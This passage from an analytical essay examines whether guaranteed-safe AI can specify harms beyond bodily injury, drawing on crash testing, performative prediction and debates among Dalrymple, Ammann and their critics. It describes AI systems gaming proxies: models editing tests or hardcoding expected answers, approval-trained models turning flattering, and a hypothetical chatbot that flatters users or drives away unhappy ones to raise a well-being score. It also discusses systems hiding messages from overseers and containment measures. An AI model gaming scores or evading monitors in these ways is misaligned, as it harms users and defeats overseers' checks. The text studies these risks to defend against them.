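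In such a crash, the forces bypass most of the structure that absorbs energy in a wider impact. Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings in New IIHS Frontal Crash* reports that IIHS's president said most carmakers designed their vehicles to "ace" the existing tests. Volvo, which had run its own similar small-overlap tests since the late 1980s, made one of the two cars with good ratings. Carmakers had improved what the older test measured, and its ratings no longer distinguished most cars from one another. This does not mean that the older test was useless or that carmakers had made small-overlap crashes more dangerous.

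Carmakers also had good reason to react to the new test. Cicchino's survey found that dealers sold 41% more Volvo S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating. Honda, for example, reduced intrusion into the driver's space in its CR-V from more than a foot to 5 inches (IIHS, *Safety gains ground*, 2014).

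Some of the changes reduced one risk but increased another. In *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014) compared eight vehicle models before and after redesign. Intrusion fell in all of them, by 6 to 45 centimetres. But stiffer structures subjected the vehicle to higher acceleration, and structures that pushed it away from the barrier threw the dummy further sideways. In three cases the seat belts and airbags did not compensate, and the risk of injury rose.

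IIHS also ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Its *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have earned a good rating there. The worst, a Toyota RAV4, had 13 inches more intrusion on the passenger's side than on the driver's. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to protect drivers first if that was quicker, so this was not exactly cheating. IIHS later rated the passenger's side too, and nearly every vehicle now does well on both.

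The effort did save lives. Between 2012 and 2020, drivers of vehicles with a good small-overlap rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The benefit in small-overlap crashes alone is probably larger, but federal crash databases do not record which crashes are small-overlap.

Throughout, human tissue responded to force as before, but carmakers changed how a car's rating related to the forces on its occupants. A guarantee about bodily harm can therefore weaken like any other if it rests on a rating instead of the force itself. Because the tissue response was stable, engineers could put a dummy in the new kind of crash and estimate the injuries from measurements they already understood. With distress, the person's response to the exposure can change along with everyone's behaviour.

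### Predictions that change what they predict

Mathematical models can include such reactions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if decisions based on it influence the outcome it was meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges more interest to people it expects to default, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default.

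Let θ stand for the numbers that define a predictive model. D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results when the bank uses that model, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z. Ordinary machine learning treats the distribution as fixed. Here the bank uses one model, collects data on what happened, and fits the next model to those data:

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ_current)

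A model is *performatively stable* if this retraining returns the same model, which means that no other model would fit the outcomes it produces any better. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The three quantities are:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, which limits how far the distribution moves when θ changes by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, counting work as the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.
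- γ, the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards on either side of its minimum.
- β, the smoothness of the loss, which limits how quickly its slope changes when the model or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if εβ/γ is below 1. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose every driver avoids a road when an app predicts a jam and takes it when the app predicts none. A prediction of a jam then empties the road, the retrained app predicts no jam, and the road fills again.

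A one-variable version of the bank example, with invented figures, shows how the condition works. Let θ be the default rate the bank predicts for its borrowers, and suppose the actual rate is

actual rate = 0.05 + ε·θ

If the loss is squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the bank starts by predicting 5%. It observes a rate of 7.5% and predicts that next, then observes 8.75%, then about 9.4%. The predictions approach 10%, where 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. If ε were 1.2, the predictions would be 5%, 11%, 18.2% and 26.8%, and within eight rounds of retraining the formula would give a rate above 100%.

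At 10% the bank's prediction matches the data exactly, but half of the defaults result from the bank's own response to it, so an accurate model can be harmful. Perdomo and colleagues also define a *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest loss after people have reacted to it, but minimising this loss need not reduce harm either. Suppose the actual default rate were 0.6 + 0.3θ. The stable prediction would be about 86%, with an average squared error of 0.12. If the bank predicted 100%, defaults would rise to 90%, but the error would fall to 0.10 because borrowers' behaviour would be easier to predict.

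To use this theory in a guarantee, a designer has to know how strongly people react. If ε is at most 0.5 in the original example, a verifier can show that the stable default rate is no higher than 10%. If the evidence shows only that ε lies between 0.2 and 0.9, the stable rate could be anywhere from 6.25% to 50%. The bank could narrow this range by charging randomly chosen borrowers different interest rates, but a government can't easily do the same with its constitution.

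Perdomo and colleagues expect the reaction to be unknown in general, and their credit-scoring simulation used real data on borrowers but an assumed reaction. According to a survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), their approach differs from others mainly in assuming that the reaction is smooth instead of modelling what people want. The designer therefore needs only a limit on the reaction, not an explanation of it.

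The theory also requires the same model to produce the same distribution whenever somebody uses it. But people's standards and expectations can shift for reasons other than the model, as they may have done while the noise-annoyance curves drifted. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related problem of detecting drift caused by a model's own predictions.

### A system that pursues a well-being score

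A bank that retrains its model isn't looking for ways to make people default, but an AI system that developers reward for a high score may find any action that raises it, including actions no one considered when they validated the score. Suppose a chatbot has to keep its users' average well-being score, on a scale from 0 to 100, above 60. Nine hundred users score 70 and a hundred score 20, so the average is 65. If the chatbot becomes so unpleasant to the unhappy users that they leave, the average rises to 70 although nobody feels better.

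The score can also mislead about a single user who stays. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each conversation in which the chatbot gives practical help raises both her well-being and her score by one point. Each conversation in which it flatters her lowers her well-being by half a point but raises her score by two, because she wants to please the chatbot when she answers the questionnaire. Earlier chatbots could only give practical help, so in their data the score follows well-being perfectly. A more capable chatbot that maximises the score will flatter her every time, so over ten conversations her score rises by 20 points while her well-being falls by 5. A verifier could prove that the score never drops, and the whole 5-point loss would be missed harm.

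Performative prediction helps only to a limited extent here, because ε has to bound people's reaction to every model the designer might use. An estimate of ε from chatbots that never flattered anyone doesn't bound the effect of a chatbot that flatters its users. A more capable system can choose from more actions, including more that the old data don't cover.

Recent AI systems exploit proxies when they can. Evaluators have repeatedly asked language models for working programs and caught them editing the tests instead, or writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Models trained on users' approval tend to become more flattering. These cases show that developers cannot assume a system will pursue a score only in the ways they intended, though they don't show that a chatbot would damage someone's mental health to raise its score. In the steering-vector trial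 by Kirk and colleagues, rewarding a system for users' attachment would have favoured greater warmth, up to a point, although warmth did not detectably improve users' emotional health.

Evaluators could catch the programming models because they could read the code and run it on new cases. For well-being, the nearest equivalent is an assessment that the chatbot neither sees nor influences, such as clinicians' interviews with a random sample of current and former users. As in the chatbot trials, the sample would have to be very large to detect rare harm. Keeping the interviews independent would also be difficult if the chatbot talks to the same people every day and can affect how they describe their own lives.

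## Whether guaranteed-safe AI claims too much

If distress, false beliefs and lost political influence are so much harder to specify than a skull fracture, guaranteed-safe AI may promise more than it can deliver. As an argument, this charge runs:

1. A guarantee that an AI system will not cause a certain harm requires a harm predicate for that harm.
2. Rigorous harm predicates exist for bodily injury because it meets conditions that psychological, economic, epistemic and political harms do not.
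3. Advanced AI threatens people with those other harms.
4. Guaranteed-safe AI therefore claims too much.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that proponents have promised guarantees against those other harms.

### What proponents have promised

The comparison with injury limits is part of the charge that guaranteed-safe AI claims too much, not part of its proponents' argument. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft, nuclear power plants, medical devices and bridges as precedents, but they don't rely on any threshold for bodily injury. They want AI developers, like developers in these industries, to be required to state the assumptions behind a quantified risk so that regulators and the public can challenge them.

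Dalrymple has used hearing to illustrate how a specification can protect people without describing everything they care about. Kolly and Segerie report the example in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a post about his early plans that he proofread. In the example, someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. But a limit that protects hearing may not protect people from annoyance. In the FAA's survey, about two thirds of residents were highly annoyed where aircraft noise averaged only 65 decibels.

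The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues promises more in some passages than in others. They define the AI safety problem as ensuring that AI systems act in ways that are not harmful or dangerous, and offer strategies for solving it "in general". The risks they list include disinformation, unfair treatment of some groups and the concentration of economic or political power, so they accept that AI threatens more than people's bodies. Two of their examples are a household robot, whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and an agent that stabilises the climate.

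Other passages in the paper claim much less. It calls "harm" a vague predicate and says that modellers will not be able to describe social phenomena as rigorously as they can describe a sensor. Its definition of a guarantee also covers estimates that become reliable only as computing time grows, and it recommends using guarantees alongside testing and other methods. A reader could fairly say that the paper's stated aims go too far, but it does acknowledge the difficulties.

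### Levels of specification

The paper sorts safety specifications into eight levels, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of this table adds invented examples for a chatbot that should not damage its users' mental health:

| Level | Kind of specification | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Human judges rate safety by intuition | Psychologists read some conversations |
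| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | "Do not harm users" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | At most 50 messages per user per day |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | A formula limits how often a network labels users "distressed" |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | A definition of distress built from hundreds of audited clauses |
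| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A complete definition of psychological harm |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, plus every other human value |

A limit on the Head Injury Criterion belongs at level 3, because engineers write it by hand for one limited property. Nobody has a level 6 specification of bodily harm either, since it would have to cover poisoning, infection and surgery as well as crashes. A limit of 50 messages a day is just as easy to write and verify, but no curve like the one for head injury shows how much harm it would prevent.

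Level 4 may look like a way around this, because a neural network can learn a concept that nobody can define. Suppose that a network detects 80% of the conversations that harm a user, and that a verifier proves it will flag at most 1 conversation in 10,000. The flagged conversations include at least 80% of the harmful ones, so

P(harm) ≤ P(flag) / 0.8

or at most 1 in 8,000. But this assumes that the network continues to detect 80% of harmful conversations. If the chatbot learns to cause harm in ways the network rarely notices, and the detection rate falls to 1%, the bound rises to 1 in 100 although the proof about flags is still correct.

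Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a proxy may match people's judgments of harm in normal situations but diverge once a system optimises for it, as Goodhart's law predicts. A specification for a system that plans well may therefore have to be highly accurate. They also require that a system be able, at least in principle, to satisfy its specification completely, so that raising a score beyond the required level gains nothing. This reduces the pressure to exploit the proxy, but a chatbot could still reach the required score by flattering its users.

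Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI suggest two ways to avoid defining harm precisely. One is to use a conservative specification, such as a requirement that the system have no incentive to influence the outside world. The other is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. For example, engineers can't formally define which images show a pedestrian, but they can require that a self-driving car not hit anything. For a chatbot, specifying the whole system is no easier than specifying its parts, because the outcome that matters is the state of the user.

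A guarantee therefore requires only a condition that holds whenever the harm occurs and that the verifier can show to be rare. It does not always require a harm predicate, contrary to the charge. The harder task is finding a condition that covers the harm without also covering most of what makes the system useful.

### Critics of formal guarantees and a reply

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considers the criticisms by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive.

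Dickson argues that proofs apply to simplified models, not to the world itself. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely or that a transistor would not fail. He concludes that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, strong guarantees that drones will never hurt people, or chatbots proven never to misinform.

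This criticism applies even to bodily harm. Drones can injure people, and researchers know a good deal about how much force a body can withstand, but Dickson still doubts the guarantee because nobody can model a drone's surroundings well enough. For some bodily harms, the world model may limit a guarantee more than the specification does.

Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can correctly put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value. Monitors can also compare the model with incoming data while the system runs, and switch to a more cautious controller if the two diverge.

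Errors in the model still accumulate over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If the chance of failure at each step, ε, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of no failure is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. One proposal is to deploy a system for a limited time and verify it again before it continues.

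Ammann describes a design that makes such short guarantees more useful. A capable controller runs the system as long as a simpler backup controller could still return it to safety. The verifier checks that recovery remains possible over the next few steps, and the backup takes over before the system leaves the recoverable region. This design suits a power grid, where engineers can measure the state and know which faults they can reverse. It suits a user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot much less well. A hundred one-day proofs would not rule out a decline over a hundred days unless the model used in the proofs tracked that decline. Nobody has a backup controller that reliably reverses it, either.

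In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, objects that guaranteed-safe AI has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather list the threats directly and ask why each would or would not be a problem. He still supports using formal methods alongside other methods.

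Turning a safety problem into an explicit assumption can be progress if the assumption is easier to check. Writing down a head-injury curve did this for crash safety, because others could compare the curve with real injuries. An assumption about how conversations cause depression would be just as explicit, but until somebody can test it, stating it formally does little to make the guarantee more trustworthy.

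Whether a safety proof is feasible can depend on exactly what it must show, as a dispute about DNA synthesis illustrates. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann answers that one could show a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body. It would be enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and rule out any pair that would let the virus in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

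In a comment on the reply, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, says the proposal was simpler still. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This requires no model of disease, because the board's judgment replaces a harm predicate. But the 2024 paper also describes an agent that verifies whether the risk of a sequence's harmful applications stays below some bound, which is much closer to what Hatfield-Dodds was criticising.

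### The concession about chatbots

Ammann concedes much of this criticism. She does not think guaranteed-safe AI is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety in it seems intractable. It is also less suited to problems that depend on individual behaviour, unless differences between people average out over large numbers. She considers it a good fit for electricity grids, supply chains and research processes, where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics do not dominate.

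However, some of the systems she has in mind may be unsafe to talk to because they can model and exploit human psychology. She proposes keeping such a system in a secure container and releasing only answers that pass a formal check, so that people never interact with it directly. This would control psychological harm without defining it, but people could not have conversations with the system.

She adds that guarantees for infrastructure could reduce the damage that hostile people or AI systems can do. A power grid with provably secure software would resist an attack no matter which system launched it, so its engineers would not need to specify how an attacker thinks. But a secure grid would not protect someone whom a chatbot talks into a delusion.

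A commenter beneath the reply, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, sharpens the charge. The commenter argues that proponents discuss closed, well-understood fields and exclude natural language when they claim guarantees are feasible, but say current or near-future AI needs guarantees when they claim they are important. The commenter grants that different people often make the two claims. This seems a fair criticism of the 2024 paper, which argues from risks as broad as disinformation and political power but lists mostly technical systems among its near-term applications. It is less fair to the reply, which states its limits.

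Another commenter, who works on the approach, calls the name "guaranteed-safe AI" a misnomer if the method is only one imperfect layer of protection among several. Ammann says the approach doesn't promise 100% safety, and that a guarantee can be an upper bound on a probability. The word "safe" still suggests freedom from harm in general, although the proof covers only one specification relative to one model.

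### Is every specification of harm incomplete?

A more radical criticism holds that no amount of research would make a specification of harm complete. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues for this with information theory. Let O be the correct classification of a case as harmful or harmless, and I the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain someone is about O before consulting the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that if harm is external to the specification, then

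I(O; I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains. The proof is only a sketch. Because O is external, Young reasons, it contains information that the specification lacks, whereas a perfect specification would determine O completely.

The theorem depends on what "external" means. Suppose a regulator outside the company defines harm as a contact force above 100 newtons, and the company copies that rule into its specification. The definition of harm came from outside, yet the specification classifies every case correctly and the two sides of the inequality are equal. To exclude this case, "external" must mean that the specification doesn't fully determine what counts as harm, which the theorem was supposed to prove. Young acknowledges that others could challenge the assumptions about external reference.

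The paper's more useful idea is *semantic entropy*, which measures how much people disagree about what a word means. If a third of people take "harm" to mean physical injury, a third emotional distress and a third economic damage, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If everyone agreed, it would be zero. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones, which fits the evidence on injury scales and distress. But disagreement about harm is a social fact that can change, as it did when experts agreed on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, so it does not prove that every specification must fail.

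Even a sound version of the theorem would leave conservative specifications untouched. Suppose that 10% of a system's possible actions are harmful, so H(O) is 0.47 bits. Specification A forbids 20% of actions, including every harmful one. Specification B forbids 9.9% of actions, all of them harmful, and lets the remaining 0.1% through:

| Specification | Harmful actions it allows | Harmless actions it forbids | I(O; I) / H(O) |
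|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 in 9 | 0.57 |
| B | 1 in 100 | None | 0.98 |

Young proposes the ratio in the last column as a measure of alignment, with lower values meaning more danger. B scores much better, although only A prevents all the harm. A guarantee needs a specification that prevents all harm, and A does this even though it is incomplete in Young's sense.

The theorem therefore counts mainly against level 7, a complete encoding of what people want, which proponents don't need. Later that year, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) repeated the claim that any specification of harm is incomplete, but proposed safety limits that hardware enforces whatever the software does. This is similar to one of the 2024 paper's suggestions, chips that provably work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

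### Limiting exposure without measuring harm

A designer can limit whatever might cause a harm even if nobody can measure the harm itself. Ammann proposes such a limit for a powerful system that might hide messages in its answers. A verifier would check that each answer is both correct and the only correct answer. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information.

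A reader asked in the comments how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. Another suggested treating bits like a dose and assuming that people are safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than N bits in total. The limit would have to depend on the time period, since a thousand bits of manipulation in a minute may be more dangerous than the same number over a year. The commenter added that nobody knows a good value for N, and that a system could leak extra bits by answering some questions faster than others.

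A simple calculation shows what this limit could achieve. Let p be the probability that a message chosen without the system's influence would harm a given reader. If the system can only choose among 2^N such messages, then even if it always finds a harmful one when there is one,

P(harm) ≤ 2^N · p

If p is one in a million, ten bits give a bound of about 1 in 1,000. With twenty bits, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. An ordinary sentence can carry more than twenty bits, so the bound could work for a system that approves or rejects plans for a power grid, but not for a conversation. The bound also depends on p, so somebody would have to measure how often ordinary messages cause harm.

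Capping hours of use or messages per day has the same weakness, because designers can't derive a bound on depression from the cap without a causal curve relating use to depression.

### An agent that cannot move money without consent

A specification can also forbid a procedure, whether or not it causes harm in a particular case. The 2024 paper gives the example of a machine that provably nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Suppose that a bank's customers use an AI agent to pay their bills. Its designers could require that for every transfer x there is an approval c such that

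- the account owner signed c on her own device;
- c names the same payee and the same amount as x;
- she signed c no more than 24 hours before x;
- no other transfer uses c.

The verifier needs a model of the bank's software and the approval device, but no model of the customer's mind. Within that model, it could prove that the agent never makes an unapproved transfer, without estimating any injury curve. The rule would sometimes be too strict. If the customer were in hospital and couldn't approve a transfer, the agent couldn't pay her rent.

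The rule also misses an important harm. Suppose the agent recommends a fraudulent investment fund, and the customer believes it and approves a transfer of £8,000. She loses her money even though the agent has obeyed every part of the specification. In the missed-harm inequality, the certified term is zero and the other term contains the whole loss. A signature is only a proxy for consent. To require that she understand what she was signing, the designers would need a predicate for her beliefs, which would make the financial rule an epistemic one.

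They could add a cap on exposure instead. If the bank never lets the agent transfer more than £500 a month, she can't lose more than that through the agent's transfers, whatever she believes. Nobody has to run an experiment to find the dose-response relation, because the exposure and the loss are both amounts of money. This weakens the premise that rigorous predicates exist only for bodily injury, since a bound on direct financial loss can be more exact than any bound on skull fractures.

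The cap doesn't limit losses in welfare, since £500 may be a week's spending for one customer and all the savings of another. It also doesn't stop the agent from persuading a customer to go to the bank and transfer the rest of her money herself. Designers could prevent the agent from discussing investments, but those discussions are what make it useful as an adviser.

### Deontic sufficiency and boundaries

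A collection of such prohibitions might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, even if it fails to prevent many others. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a post by Dalrymple (davidad), calls this the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*. He has since marked the post as largely outdated by his ARIA thesis, but it explains why he did not think safety required a complete account of human values.

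The hypothesis concerns features of a *trajectory*, meaning a possible course of events in the world model. Each feature has a score of zero or below, and a negative score indicates that something has gone wrong. Dalrymple's hypothesis is that people can find a set of features they understand such that

- if all the scores are close to zero, humanity is very likely to be safe from existential catastrophe;
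- an AI system could feasibly keep them there.

He describes the goal as a formal property Q that would conservatively limit some of the most important bad outcomes and ensure a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He cites the law as a precedent, since societies wrote increasingly formal rules about what counts as definitely bad. The comparison has a weakness because courts interpret laws when an unforeseen case arises, while a verifier applies the specification as written.

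If the hypothesis is true, it answers much of the charge that guaranteed-safe AI claims too much, because it makes a narrower claim. Property Q need not cover depression, and a system could satisfy it while making millions of people miserable, provided that humanity survived and nobody fell below a minimum standard of living. Specifying that minimum would still require an economic measure, with all the choices that involves.

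It also matters how long Q has to be sufficient. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple was optimistic about finding rules that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, yet Dalrymple suggested that the people in charge might let the top-level AI policy run that long. A slow loss of human influence like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen well within that time.

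For the content of Q, he hoped to use the concept of a *boundary*, which Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant were trying to formalise. The mathematical tool is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside of something from the outside. For a person, let I be her internal state, B the state of her skin, senses and actions, and E the state of her surroundings. Roughly, the boundary is intact if

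P(I at t+1 | I, B, E at t) = P(I at t+1 | I, B at t)

This means her surroundings affect her only through the boundary. If someone stabs her, what happens inside her depends directly on the knife, so the equation fails. A system with a rule against breaking the equation would need no theory of what people value. Dalrymple expected such a rule to prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

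A surgeon crosses a patient's boundary to help her, so a specification that forbids crossing people's boundaries would have to allow for consent. A system might also do great harm without crossing anyone's boundary. Suppose AI systems run the whole economy until people no longer know how to feed themselves, and then stop. Many people will starve. One reply is that the systems broke a promise to keep people supplied, and that breaking it should count as a violation. The specification would then need a formal account of promises as well as boundaries.

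A more basic limit is that boundaries work best for harms that bypass a person's senses and choices, whereas psychological, epistemic and political harms often work through them. A lie reaches a person through her ears like any other sentence, so the equation still holds. The same is true of flattery, propaganda and a sincere recommendation of a bad investment. A designer could redraw the boundary so that manipulation counts as a violation, but would then have to define which influences a person would accept on reflection.

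### ARIA's change of direction

The 2026 version of ARIA's programme emphasises proof tools and cybersecurity, which also moves it towards specifications that do not require a measure of harm. Ammann had already given several reasons to favour software in her reply to critics. Engineers had built seL4, a formally verified operating system core, and an American defence programme had shown that formal methods could eliminate all exploitable bugs. This work had needed a lot of expert labour, but AI was getting better at it. The best success rate on miniF2F, a test of formal mathematical proof, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. She also argued that an AI system that finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, while verified software could leave attackers with no bugs to find.

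These reasons concern feasibility and strategic value, so the change of direction doesn't imply that other harms are impossible to specify. But software does avoid the difficulty. Engineers can state exactly that a program must never read memory outside its own block, and every observer can agree on what counts as a violation. The rule can even prevent harms that nobody can measure. If verified software keeps intruders out of an electoral register, it prevents the political damage they would have done, without anyone having to quantify it.

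The charge of overreach is therefore much weaker against this programme than against the broadest statements of the 2024 paper. Verified software blocks harms that depend on a flaw in the code. It does not stop a chatbot that runs exactly as designed from persuading its users of something false, and Ammann herself considers a formal specification of safety intractable for such a system.
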